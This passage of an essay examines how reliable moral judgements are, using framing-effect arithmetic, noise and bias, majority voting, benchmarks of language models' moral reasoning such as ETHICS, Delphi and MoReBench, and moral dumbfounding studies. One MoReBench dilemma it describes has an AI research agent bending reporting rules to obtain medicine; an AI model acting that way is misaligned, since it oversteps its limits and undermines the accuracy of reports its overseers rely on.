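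Necessary truths are a problem here too, because a belief in one cannot be false and so seems to be safe. Williamson replies that the person must also avoid error in similar cases. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine someone who works out tips by unreliable rules that happen to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. His belief that the tip is $2.00 is unsafe, because the same rules would have given him a wrong answer for another bill. Roland and Cogburn doubt that this kind of reply works.

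Topey raises a different objection, that a belief can be safe without responding to the facts at all. For example, the governor who always finds for the servant could not easily go wrong in a colony where masters are bound to be at fault, even if he ignored the evidence.

It is also unclear which cases count as similar. Clarke-Doane and Baras say they have no helpful answer and compare the difficulty to the generality problem that troubled Goldman. A narrow enough description of the governor's method would cover only the case being judged, and then every correct verdict would come from a perfectly reliable method.

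Nobody has solved this problem, but an examiner can keep it from doing much harm by choosing the range of cases before looking at the results. People should also be able to tell in advance which cases fall within the range. They can do this for "wage disputes", but not for "disputes in which his instincts are sound", which they can identify only once they know the right answers.

Contradictory verdicts can show that a judgement is unsafe even when we don't know which verdict is correct. Suppose the governor would have decided the other way if the servant had spoken second. Either his verdict is wrong, or it is right but he could easily have reached the wrong one. If knowledge requires safety, his verdict isn't knowledge in either case.

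### How much error a contradiction proves

A framing effect, as psychologists call it, is a change in someone's verdict caused by wording, order or some other morally irrelevant feature of a case. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, uses a well-known example. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and pulling a lever would send it down a side track where it would kill one. People are more likely to agree with pulling the lever if the wording is about saving the five than if it is about killing the one.

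A person who judges an act wrong is committed to the same verdict whenever the morally relevant facts are the same. Calling the act wrong under one description and not wrong under another that differs in no morally relevant way is therefore a conflict, though not strictly a contradiction. As Demaree-Cotton points out, nobody thinks that pulling the lever becomes permissible when a person with a Scottish accent tells the story.

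Even when framing affects moral intuitions, most people may give the same verdict whichever wording they see. So although one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, it doesn't follow that these intuitions are right only half the time. As Demaree-Cotton points out, that conclusion assumes that each wording is certain to produce a different verdict.

The minimum error that the conflict proves is easy to work out for a yes-or-no question that has exactly one right answer and two equivalent, equally common ways of being presented.

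1. Let *d* be the share of judges who would reverse their verdict if they saw the other presentation. Each of them is right under one presentation and wrong under the other, so they are wrong half the time.
2. The remaining judges answer the same way under both. Let *w* be the share of all judges who are wrong both times.
3. The average error is therefore *d*/2 + *w*.
4. Since *w* cannot be less than zero, the average error is at least *d*/2.

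If 30% of judges would reverse, for example, the average error is at least 15%. The minimum is lower if one presentation is much more common than the other, because the judges who reverse might all be right under the common one. It is higher if somebody chooses the presentation to mislead. A lawyer whose client was in the wrong could make all of those judges err if he knew which order of speakers would favour his client, so the error would be at least *d*.

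Consistency puts no upper limit on error. If nobody ever reverses a verdict, *d* is zero, but the average error can be anything from 0% to 100%. For example, if the masters in a colony are always at fault, a governor who always rules for them is consistent but wrong every time.

### The car-sale study

*Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) tests how the relationship between two people affects moral judgements about what one does to the other. In one of its stories, which Demaree-Cotton describes, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda that has done 40,000 miles. He knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at 50,000 miles because of a manufacturing defect. Kathy asks him which year's cars have the defect, he tells her 1983, and she buys the car for $4,700.

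The participants rated Nick's behaviour in three versions, in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Half read the versions in that order and half in the opposite order. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated Nick's lie to a friend as worse than his lie to a stranger, compared with only 66% of those who read about the friend first.

Nobody answered in both orders, so the study has no direct record of reversals, but its figures limit how many there could have been. Some share of people, *c*, might have said "worse" only if they read about the friend first. The share who would have said it only if they read about the stranger first must then be 22% + *c*, because the totals for the two orders differ by 22 points. In total, 22% + 2*c* would reverse. *c* cannot be more than 12%, because only 12% of people did not say "worse" when they read about the stranger first.

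| Share of participants | Fewest reversals | Most reversals |
|---|---|---|
| "Worse" in both orders | 66% | 54% |
| "Worse" only with the stranger first | 22% | 34% |
| "Worse" only with the friend first | 0% | 12% |
| "Worse" in neither order | 12% | 0% |
| Would reverse (*d*) | 22% | 46% |
| Least average error from reversals (*d*/2) | 11% | 23% |

So between 22% and 46% of people would reverse, and the floor lies between 11% and 23%. Demaree-Cotton uses the 22% figure, which assumes that the order pushes everyone in the same direction. That seems likely, but the study cannot confirm it. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments, estimates that only about 45 people read the story in each order, so the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points.

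The same percentages support a stronger conclusion if exactly one answer is right. Averaged over the two orders, 77% of people said that lying to the friend was worse. If they were right, the average error rate was 23%, and if they were wrong, it was 77%. Part of this error comes from disagreement between people that doesn't depend on the order, which a count of reversals leaves out. The minimum error rate implied by reversals is more useful when there is only one judge and his reversals are the only evidence of his mistakes.

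Demaree-Cotton was replying to Sinnott-Armstrong, who uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitions. He suggests that a belief is not justified if the person ought to put the chance of error as high as 45%. A minimum error rate of 11% or even 23% is well short of that, so Demaree-Cotton is right that this study doesn't prove his point. But she also treats the share of people who would keep their verdict, 78% here, as a measure of how reliable they are, when it measures only how stable they are, since all of them could be wrong.

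She also points out that a figure like 22% could mean that everyone is swayed about a fifth of the time, or that about a fifth of people are swayed every time and the rest never are. Existing studies had not distinguished between these, and she suspects the truth is somewhere in between. The difference matters when choosing a governor, because if some people are always swayed, the colony could identify them with a few repeated tests and appoint somebody else.

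Finally, all these calculations assume that the two presentations are equivalent. Some experiments change who pulls the lever, from "John" to "you". Sinnott-Armstrong considers this change morally irrelevant, but Demaree-Cotton disagrees. Readers know about their own motives and abilities but not John's, so they may be judging a different case. If she is right, both verdicts could be correct.

### Noise and bias

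Verdicts on the same case can scatter, which statisticians call noise, or they can all err in the same direction, which is bias. Contradictions reveal noise, but they reveal bias only when the bias changes with how the case is presented, as in a framing effect.

Suppose a court has to say how blameworthy a master is on a scale from 0 to 100, and stipulate that the right answer is 60. One governor hears the case on three occasions and answers 50, 60 and 70. Another answers 80, 80 and 80. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to square each error and take the average:

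- The governor who varies has errors of −10, 0 and 10. The squares are 100, 0 and 100, and their average is about 67.
- The governor who never varies has an error of 20 each time, so the average square is 400.

A test of consistency would rank these two governors in the wrong order. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures the scatter. The governor who varies has no bias and a variance of about 67, so the average squared error is about 67. The other has a bias of 20 and no variance, which gives 400. A third governor who answered 70, 80 and 90 would have both faults and an average squared error of about 467.

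Noise can be the worse fault if there is enough of it. If the right answer is 60, answers of 20, 60 and 100 are right on average, but their average squared error is about 1,067, and the master who got 100 was given an answer 40 too high.

Noise is easier to reduce than bias. If the right answer is 60, averaging verdicts of 50, 60 and 70 gives 60, but averaging 80, 80 and 80 still gives 80. In real cases, nobody has the right answer to compare the verdicts with. People can still see how much a governor's verdicts scatter by asking him again, but to find his bias they need some independent idea of the right answer.

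### When a vote helps

Yes-or-no verdicts cannot be averaged in this way, but people can take a majority. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 when this improves accuracy. Suppose the governor hears the same case three times, each time as if it were new, and has a 0.7 chance of being right each time, whatever he decided at the other hearings. The chance that he is right all three times is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and the chance that he is right exactly twice is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority verdict therefore has a 0.784 chance of being right. With eleven hearings, this rises to about 0.92.

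By the same arithmetic, taking the majority of a poor judge's verdicts makes him less accurate. If he has a 0.4 chance of being right each time, the majority of three verdicts has a 0.352 chance of being right, and the majority of eleven has a chance of about 0.25.

Someone who is right 30% of the time contradicts himself as often as someone who is right 70% of the time, so the governor's contradictions don't show which kind of judge he is. Similarly, agreement between two judges doesn't show whether they are a good pair or a bad one.

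Condorcet's result also requires that the governor be more likely right than wrong on every question. Suppose he always gets the same seven questions in ten right and the other three wrong. His accuracy is still 0.7, but taking a majority vote over repeated hearings would not raise it, because he gives the same answers each time.

Voting can reduce accuracy even when his average accuracy is good. Suppose he has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.4 chance on the other half. A single hearing is right 65% of the time. A majority of three raises this to about 66%, but a majority of eleven lowers it to about 62%. The eight extra votes add little accuracy on the questions he usually gets right, and they make him wrong more often on the others.

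People often put the same question to a language model several times and take the most common answer. The answers can vary because the software usually chooses among likely words partly at random. The vote removes some of that randomness and leaves the answer the model was most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more certain to select it. The vote also will not remove a framing effect if every attempt uses the same wording. Even if the wording varies, the vote corrects only errors that do not persist across all the wordings. Averaging can also turn unstable verdicts into a ranking that looks stable, so such a ranking is weak evidence that the model has settled views.

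### Differences that involve no error

A change of mind does not always imply a mistake. Suppose a governor has money to give to one of two equally good charities, a hospital and a school. He chooses the hospital this year but would have chosen the school in a different mood. Both choices fit his view if he thinks he may give to either, and he has contradicted himself only if he thinks he ought to give to the hospital rather than the school.

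According to *Nozick's Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick noticed that cases like this cause trouble for his account of right action. If "right" means "permitted", adherence is too demanding, because it would require a person to give to the hospital whenever that was permitted. If "right" means "mandatory", sensitivity is too demanding, because it would forbid giving to the hospital when that was only one of several good options. So Nozick used "permitted" for sensitivity and "mandatory" for adherence. If the act were not permitted, the person would not do it, and if it were mandatory, the person would. The person is then free to choose between permissible options.

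The error floor calculation assumed exactly one right answer, so it doesn't apply here. If 40% of people would give to a different charity after reading the question in a different order, none of them has necessarily made a mistake. Experimenters who want to measure moral error therefore have to ask whether an act is wrong, not just what the participant would do. Demaree-Cotton excludes studies that asked people only for a choice or a preference from her analysis.

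A range of amounts can also be permissible. If any award between £8 and £10 would compensate the servant fairly, a governor who awards £8 in one case and £10 in another just like it has made no error about fair compensation, although the servant who received £8 might reasonably feel aggrieved.

Choices that are each permissible can still be wrong taken together. If two applicants for a post are equally deserving, the governor may appoint either. But if he faces a hundred such pairs and always appoints the applicant from his own town, he is probably treating the others unfairly.

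### Conditions for tracking the truth inconsistently

A single verdict from a noisy judge doesn't meet Nozick's conditions, since the judge might well have said the opposite on the same facts. But a way of judging can produce conflicting verdicts and still track the truth as a general tendency, under these conditions:

1. For each kind of question in the stated range, the judge is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one. A good average over all the questions is not enough.
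2. When a morally relevant fact changes the right answer, the judge's more frequent verdict changes with it. Otherwise he may simply be giving the answer that is usually correct in his colony.
3. Whatever causes the scatter is unrelated to who is in the right. If the order of speaking sways the governor, chance should settle the order and not the richer party's lawyer.
4. If people rely on a majority of several verdicts, the errors in those verdicts are largely independent. Asking a prejudiced man eleven times does not help.
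5. Where the judge chooses differently between options in similar cases, each option is permissible, and so is the overall pattern of his choices.

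## Studies that compare verdicts with a standard

To find out how often the governor is right, somebody has to compare his decisions with a list of correct ones, or an answer key. In an interview for *Google DeepMind wants to know if chatbots are just virtue signaling*, William Isaac, a researcher at the AI company Google DeepMind, said that coding and mathematics have clear-cut answers that people can check. Few moral questions have such answers, so anyone who tests moral judgement must decide whose verdicts to count as correct. Cummins's calibration problem then applies again to whoever they choose.

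A score against an imperfect key is hard to interpret. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the key is right 90% of the time. A judge who always matches the key is also right 90% of the time. A judge who matches it 95% of the time could be right anywhere from 85% to 95% of the time, depending on whether he departs from the key where it is right or where it is wrong. So a judge can lose marks by being more accurate than the key, and we can't tell from his score alone whether this has happened.

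### Four kinds of answer key

| Answer key | What it assumes | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that nearly everyone accepts | Near-unanimity is a sign of truth | The verdict |
| An expert's opinion | Expertise in ethics leads to better verdicts | The verdict, often together with the reasons |
| Philosophers' lists of points a good answer should make | Good answers to the same case share most of their points | The stated reasons |
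| Fables with a known moral | The traditional moral is the right reading | The interpretation of a story |

Near-unanimous verdicts are the safest standard in one respect. If a judge thinks it is fine to poison a neighbour's well for fun, hardly anybody will conclude that the standard is wrong. But judging easy cases correctly is weak evidence of reliability on hard ones, since a judge might settle the easy ones just by noticing words like "poison". Near-unanimity also depends on whom the researchers ask. In the slaveholding towns of *Huckleberry Finn*, a poll of the white inhabitants might have been nearly unanimous that Huck was wrong to protect Jim.

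Fables avoid that difficulty only because they test whether a reader can identify a story's moral, rather than whether the reader can judge what is right. Matteo Marcuzzo and colleagues used them in *Morables* (2025), a test of abstract moral reasoning in language models. In one of Aesop's fables, an ant refuses to feed a grasshopper who has sung all summer. A reader can correctly say that the moral is to prepare for winter and still think that the ant ought to have shared her food.

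*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that existing evaluations of language models may be inadequate because they focus mainly on whether a model can match human judgements. Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so a model can differ from one group's answers without being wrong.

### ETHICS and Delphi

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a test made up of short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. They aimed to include only scenarios with clear answers. A language model gives a verdict on each scenario, and the researchers compare it with the human verdict. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations. A user could type in an act and get back a brief verdict.

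In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) accept that Delphi reproduces common moral intuitions well, but deny that predicting people's verdicts is the same as reasoning about morality. They compare Delphi with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions, which would repeat people's mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller.

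This objection matters less if the question is only about reliability. A system that predicts popular verdicts is as reliable as those verdicts, provided its predictions stay accurate on new cases. A more serious problem is the evidence that they don't stay accurate. Kilov and colleagues cite 2022 work by Joshua Albrecht and colleagues, who found that language models could get "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. Albrecht's team could also reverse a model's verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. When a model gives conflicting verdicts on the same moral question, at least one must be wrong, so the high scores overstated how reliable the models were.

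### Asking people which answer is better

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes the result as showing that a model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

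The ratings show only how people perceived the advice, because the raters had no answer key. If Appiah told a reader to confess to her sister and the model told her to keep quiet, the ratings would show which advice people preferred, not which was right. If both told her to confess, the ratings would mostly compare how well they explained it. Raters who cannot detect mistakes, like the ninety-nine men in Thurlow's remark about Mansfield, would presumably still rate the advice highly.

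Ratings would be better evidence if people could recognise good moral advice more reliably than they can produce it. Diners can judge a soup they could not have cooked because they taste it, but the people rating advice never see what happened to anyone who followed it.

Kilov and colleagues also relied on ratings by members of the public, but they asked about five parts of the task separately:

1. identifying the morally relevant features of a case
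2. weighing how important each one is
3. explaining why each one matters
4. combining these reasons into an overall verdict
5. recognising what further information would help

In the first experiment, six language models released between May 2024 and February 2025 and 22 members of the public answered twelve short cases from published collections. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case, and 590 other people then compared the answers two at a time. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five parts, and several models' answers did better.

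Kilov and colleagues suspected that the published cases made the task too easy. Their writers usually leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" or "lie" that show what is at stake. Real cases are not prepared in this way. The governor may have to pick the master's promise out of an hour of talk about the harvest and other unrelated matters before he can weigh it.

For the second experiment, the researchers therefore took stories from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. The same six models answered twelve of these cases. This time three of them did significantly worse than members of the public at identifying the relevant features, and two did worse at weighing them. None differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

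Kilov and colleagues gave each system a score *b*, with the human answers fixed at zero. The chance that people prefer a system's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + e^−*b*). At identifying relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by the AI company Anthropic in February 2025, scored 0.14 on the published cases in the first experiment and −0.35 on the new cases in the second. People would therefore have preferred its answer to the human one about 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% of the time on the new ones. That decline is real but moderate, and GPT-4o did not differ significantly from the human answers on the new cases.

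The experiments cannot show exactly what caused the decline. The published cases, unlike the new ones, may have been in the models' training data. The people who answered and rated the cases also changed between the experiments. Most of the raters were in North America the first time and in Britain the second. A cleaner test would present the same new cases with and without the irrelevant details.

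The raters didn't agree very closely either. On average, about 72% of those who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one in the first experiment, and 73% in the second. Both figures are above chance, but if groups of eight to twelve people chose at random, about 61% to 64% would still pick the more popular answer on average.

The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, and the raters did not prefer them to the public's answers on any of the five parts. Philosophers may be no better at such cases, which would weaken the argument for using expert opinion as an answer key. If they are better but the public cannot tell, that would weaken the argument for using public ratings. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

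### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025), a test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores only the reasoning, to avoid relying on correct verdicts. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, some about advising people and others about what an AI system should do when acting on its own. In one, a user asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

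The researchers recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote a list of at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. A second expert reviewed each list. Altogether, the lists contain 23,018 criteria, each with a weight between −3 and +3. Positive weights are for things a good answer should do and negative weights for things it should avoid.

Suppose the list for the unappealing meal had only three criteria: considering the friend's feelings (+3), suggesting a tactful way to decline (+2) and recommending an insult (−1). An answer that considered the friend's feelings but neither suggested a way to decline nor recommended an insult would earn 3 points for the first criterion and 1 for avoiding the insult, for a total of 4 out of 6, or 67%.

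Chiu and colleagues checked whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of essays received almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. This is good evidence that the criteria are even-handed, but it also means that a high score cannot show that a verdict is right. The governor who detests the master would still score well if he wrote a good opinion against him.

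*Notes on MoReBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the scoring favours explicit mention of each criterion. If the experienced governor gave only verdicts, such as "pay the woman", he would get little credit beyond the points for avoiding harmful advice, however often he was right.

Chiu and colleagues tested models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main results concern the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its final answer. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only about half of those about identifying relevant considerations. They did worst at explaining how competing considerations fit together, with an average of 41.5% according to the paper's text, although its figures for individual models average 47.9%.

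These figures are hard to interpret. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote more and so mentioned more of the criteria. Some companies release only a summary of the chain of thought, which is likely to leave things out. This may partly explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 27% for fitting considerations together.

Another language model did the scoring. Chiu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human graders, using a measure that penalises both missed criteria and undeserved credit. The model scored 76 out of 100 on the group of answers where it did worst. GPT-5 did slightly better, at 77, but cost about 80 times as much. Such a scorer may be good enough to compare averages over hundreds of cases, but its decision on any single criterion is less trustworthy.

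### Lists instead of answers

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar pointed out that the philosophers had listed what a good answer should cover, whereas the models had answered the question. So they asked each model to write its own list of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and used the same automated scorer to measure how much of the philosophers' list the model's list covered. They also scored each model's ordinary open-ended answers to the same dilemmas.

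| Model | Year of release | Score for open-ended answers | Coverage by its own lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 54.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 2023 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 58.4% | 83.1% |

The three most advanced models, at the top of the table, scored 68% to 72% for their answers, but their lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. So a model may leave a consideration out of an answer even though it would include it in a list. People do this too. Someone asked for advice about an unappealing dinner would tire the listener by raising 20 points, and leaving most of them out wouldn't show that he had never thought of them.

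Mistral 7B, one of the four small models and dating from 2023, wrote lists that covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, although its answers scored far lower. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of what matters, but the criteria may instead be too easy to cover.

The list scores may overstate the models' knowledge. To score on a criterion, an open-ended answer had to meet it, but a list only needed an item that made the same underlying point, even in quite different words. A long list also has more chances to include each point, and nothing is deducted for irrelevant items. In one sample, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with the philosophers' 23. One could test this by scoring a list that a model wrote for one dilemma against the philosophers' criteria for another. If it still covered 60%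 of them, much of the apparent knowledge would be advice that suits almost any dilemma.

Zhu and Lazar also found considerations that only the models or only the philosophers had raised. They chose the 100 cases where the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points that the models had missed. They compared each of eleven models' lists with the philosophers' and counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made. In one case, a music journalist must decide whether to write an admiring article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosophers mentioned that the rest of the band might be blameless, and only GPT-5.4 mentioned that the journalist's lifelong love of the band might bias him.

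The totals probably overstate how insightful the models are. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or how to frame the answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers and the models made similar numbers of points about consequences, harm or benefit (917 and 878).

### Rewriting the philosophers' criteria

Zhu and Lazar also suggest that open-ended answers scored low because many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. One dilemma concerns a patient who is reluctant to take medication that a therapist has recommended. A philosopher's criterion required the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist "with an unclear path forward", though an answer could be excellent without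 this point.

GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed a new version of any that broke the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, then reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 44% of the criteria. When Zhu and Lazar rescored the same answers, the average for 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Almost all of this gain came from the rewritten criteria, on which the average for three of the stronger models rose from 58.5% to 96.3%. Their average on the unchanged criteria stayed at about 87%.

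So the original scores depended heavily on how the philosophers had worded their criteria, but it is less clear that the new scores are fairer. The new version of the criterion about the therapist requires the answer to address "the practical implications of declining medication", which is vaguer and so easier to satisfy. Another criterion originally required the answer to mention the bad precedent that the patient would set by habitually ignoring the therapist's advice. The new version instead requires it to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation, given that the patient is getting worse, which is a different and more obvious point. Such rewriting removes unreasonable demands, but it can also remove the unusual insights that distinguish an excellent answer from a competent one.

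The judgement that a criterion is too specific also came from language models. What GPT-5.4 treats as common to most good answers may resemble what language models usually write, in which case the rewriting would favour them. Zhu and Lazar partly addressed this by having three models from different companies assess the criteria for 100 cases. All three flagged the philosophers' criteria as breaking the rule more often than the model-written ones. But all three flagged only 24% of the philosophers' criteria in common, well below the 44% that Zhu and Lazar changed. The three might also share biases, since they are all language models.

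With the revised criteria, scores no longer differed much between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, scored 89.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Either small models are nearly as good as large ones at this kind of reasoning, or the criteria are too easy to show the difference.

Scoring human answers to the same dilemmas against the same criteria would help to settle this. If philosophers who had never seen the lists scored about 70%, the models' original scores would not be evidence of weakness. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that, without such a comparison, it is impossible to say whether people would match more or less than 60% of the criteria.

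The reanalysis weakens the claim that language models fail to notice what matters in a carefully written dilemma, since they can produce most of the relevant considerations when asked for a list. But listing the considerations doesn't determine which should prevail. A judge could name everything that matters about the servant's wages and still find for the wrong party. Neither version of MoReBench scores the verdict, so neither can measure reliability. The results also don't cover models released later in 2026.

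### Moral performance and moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish two things a test might measure: moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, the ability to produce them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that always finds for the servant because servants are usually in the right in its training data may perform well without being competent.

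Researchers can test a model on only a limited number of cases, and users will ask about many others. Performance on those tests may not be enough to show that the model is reliable, even though performance is all that matters for Armstrong's thermometer. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, the paper argues that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". If a model's verdicts depend on the broken promise and the unpaid work, they are more likely to be right in an unfamiliar dispute than if they depend on the word "servant".

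Researchers can count a model's correct verdicts on easy cases, but not on disputed ones, where there is no agreed answer. The main reason to trust a model on disputed cases would be evidence that it uses the same morally relevant considerations that made it right on the easy ones. Haas and colleagues think that current tests do not provide this evidence. They also note that moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with the context, and that models used around the world must serve people with different moral views.

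Zhu and Lazar reply that this "scepticism should be viewed sceptically". They accept that the relation between performance and competence raises deep philosophical questions, but argue that recent papers have overstated the empirical evidence that language models reason badly about morality. Lazar is well placed to make this criticism, since he co-authored two of the works they count as sceptical, the study by Kilov and colleagues and *Beyond Verdicts*.

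Haas and colleagues claim that nobody has shown that language models are morally competent. Zhu and Lazar argue that nobody has shown that they are incompetent, at least on structured dilemmas like those in MoReBench. Both claims can be true, and the evidence from MoReBench supports both, since a low score may reflect overly narrow criteria and a high one may reflect an ability to write like a moral philosopher. Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not settle whether a model reaches its judgements for the right sort of reasons.

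More lists of considerations won't settle it either, because a list is another output. Haas and colleagues call for tests that could confirm a model's apparent competence, as well as adversarial tests that look for conditions where it breaks down. One such adversarial test would change the relevant facts of the wages case and then the irrelevant ones, as an examiner could do with the governor.

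## Experiments on whether stated reasons produce the verdict

If a judge's reasons produce his verdict, removing them should make him abandon the verdict or at least doubt it. This would be hard to test on the governor who detests the master, because he would quickly replace each failed reason with a new one. Psychologists have tried it on students, using a story meant to rule out any reason they might give.

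### Julie and Mark

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reported the interviews that made the phenomenon famous. Scott Murphy read undergraduates at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday in France. They use two forms of contraception, and both enjoy the sex. They decide not to do it again and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer.

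Murphy asked each student whether what Julie and Mark did was OK, and then argued against whatever reason the student gave for condemning it. He reminded students who mentioned inbreeding that the pair had used contraception, and students who said the pair would get hurt that in the story they did not. At the start, 20% of the students said it was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others gave several reasons, dropped each one, and ended up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

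Students also discussed Heinz, a man who steals a drug to save his wife's life. They made fewer of these unsupported declarations about Heinz than about the siblings, so an argumentative interviewer alone is not enough to make people run out of reasons.

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, used the interviews to argue against the view that moral reasoning causes moral verdicts. On his account, people who hear the story feel a flash of revulsion, know at once that the act is wrong, and only then look for reasons. If they find none, he argued, they keep the verdict because it never depended on reasons. Haidt told the magazine The Believer (2005) that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". Some students were flustered when they ran out of reasons, but others, whom Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded", were not bothered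 at all.

This was a lot to conclude from one small study. Later papers give the sample as 30 or 31 students, and the interviews appeared only as a departmental report from Lund University, not in a peer-reviewed journal. The figure of 68% who still disapproved at the end is also easy to misread, since some of them may have kept their verdict because they still had a reason that the interviewer had not answered.

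### Whether the students had reasons after all

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most people don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable several of its claims were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep the secret received an average rating of 83. The claim that sex would not damage their relationship averaged only 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the pair or the people close to them averaged 20.

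Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interviews with 28 other students and gave them a printed list of possible reasons to choose from. Twenty-one disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. The interviewer told nearly all of them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. But 17 of the 21 dropped at least one of their reasons, and 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Most of the 21 therefore showed Haidt's signs of being dumbfounded.

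At the end, the interviewer asked the participants whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and all 21 said no. When he pointed out to 17 of them that they had dropped reasons they evidently still believed, all 17 agreed that they should not have. Most explained that they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. The interview had changed what they were willing to say but had largely left their beliefs about harm unchanged.

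In their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason for their verdict. They surveyed 53 students several weeks apart and counted students as having no reason only if they accepted that the siblings, Julie and Mark, had come to no harm and also thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms somebody. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had condemned the siblings. After further interviews, only one still did so without resolving the inconsistency. Royzman and colleagues concluded that true dumbfounding is extremely rare.

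The study's other figures are more informative than the one student in 53. About 36 of the 53 students condemned the siblings, including 4 of the 14 without a reason available (29%). That leaves about 32 of the 39 with one (82%). We should expect roughly this difference if people's reasons matter to their verdicts, but also if people who find the act revolting then imagine harm to match their revulsion. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have inferred the harm from the wrongness, but reply that a belief acquired this way is still a reason the student has.

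Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, pointed out that people can condemn Julie and Mark for the risk they took, even if the story is true and no harm resulted. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely for the same reason. Julie and Mark could not have known beforehand that everything would turn out well, so an interviewer who replies that no harm was done has not answered the objection that they took a risk.

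They tested the idea on American adults, with a milder version of the story in which Julie and Mark are cousins. People who thought the act was more likely to cause harm also judged it more wrong. The correlation was 0.64 in the first experiment and 0.61 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But in the second experiment, people's disgust correlated even more strongly with their verdicts, at 0.80. Royzman and colleagues had found that physical revulsion no longer predicted students' verdicts after accounting for the students' beliefs about harm to the relationship. The two teams measured disgust differently, and neither result is strong enough to rule out disgust as a cause of the verdicts.

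A third experiment gives better evidence because Stanley and colleagues changed what people considered. They drew some people's attention to harms that could have happened but didn't, and those people gave more severe verdicts. So thinking about risk can make people judge an act more harshly. It is harder to say whether risk led people to condemn the siblings in the first place.

### Endorsing a reason and judging by it

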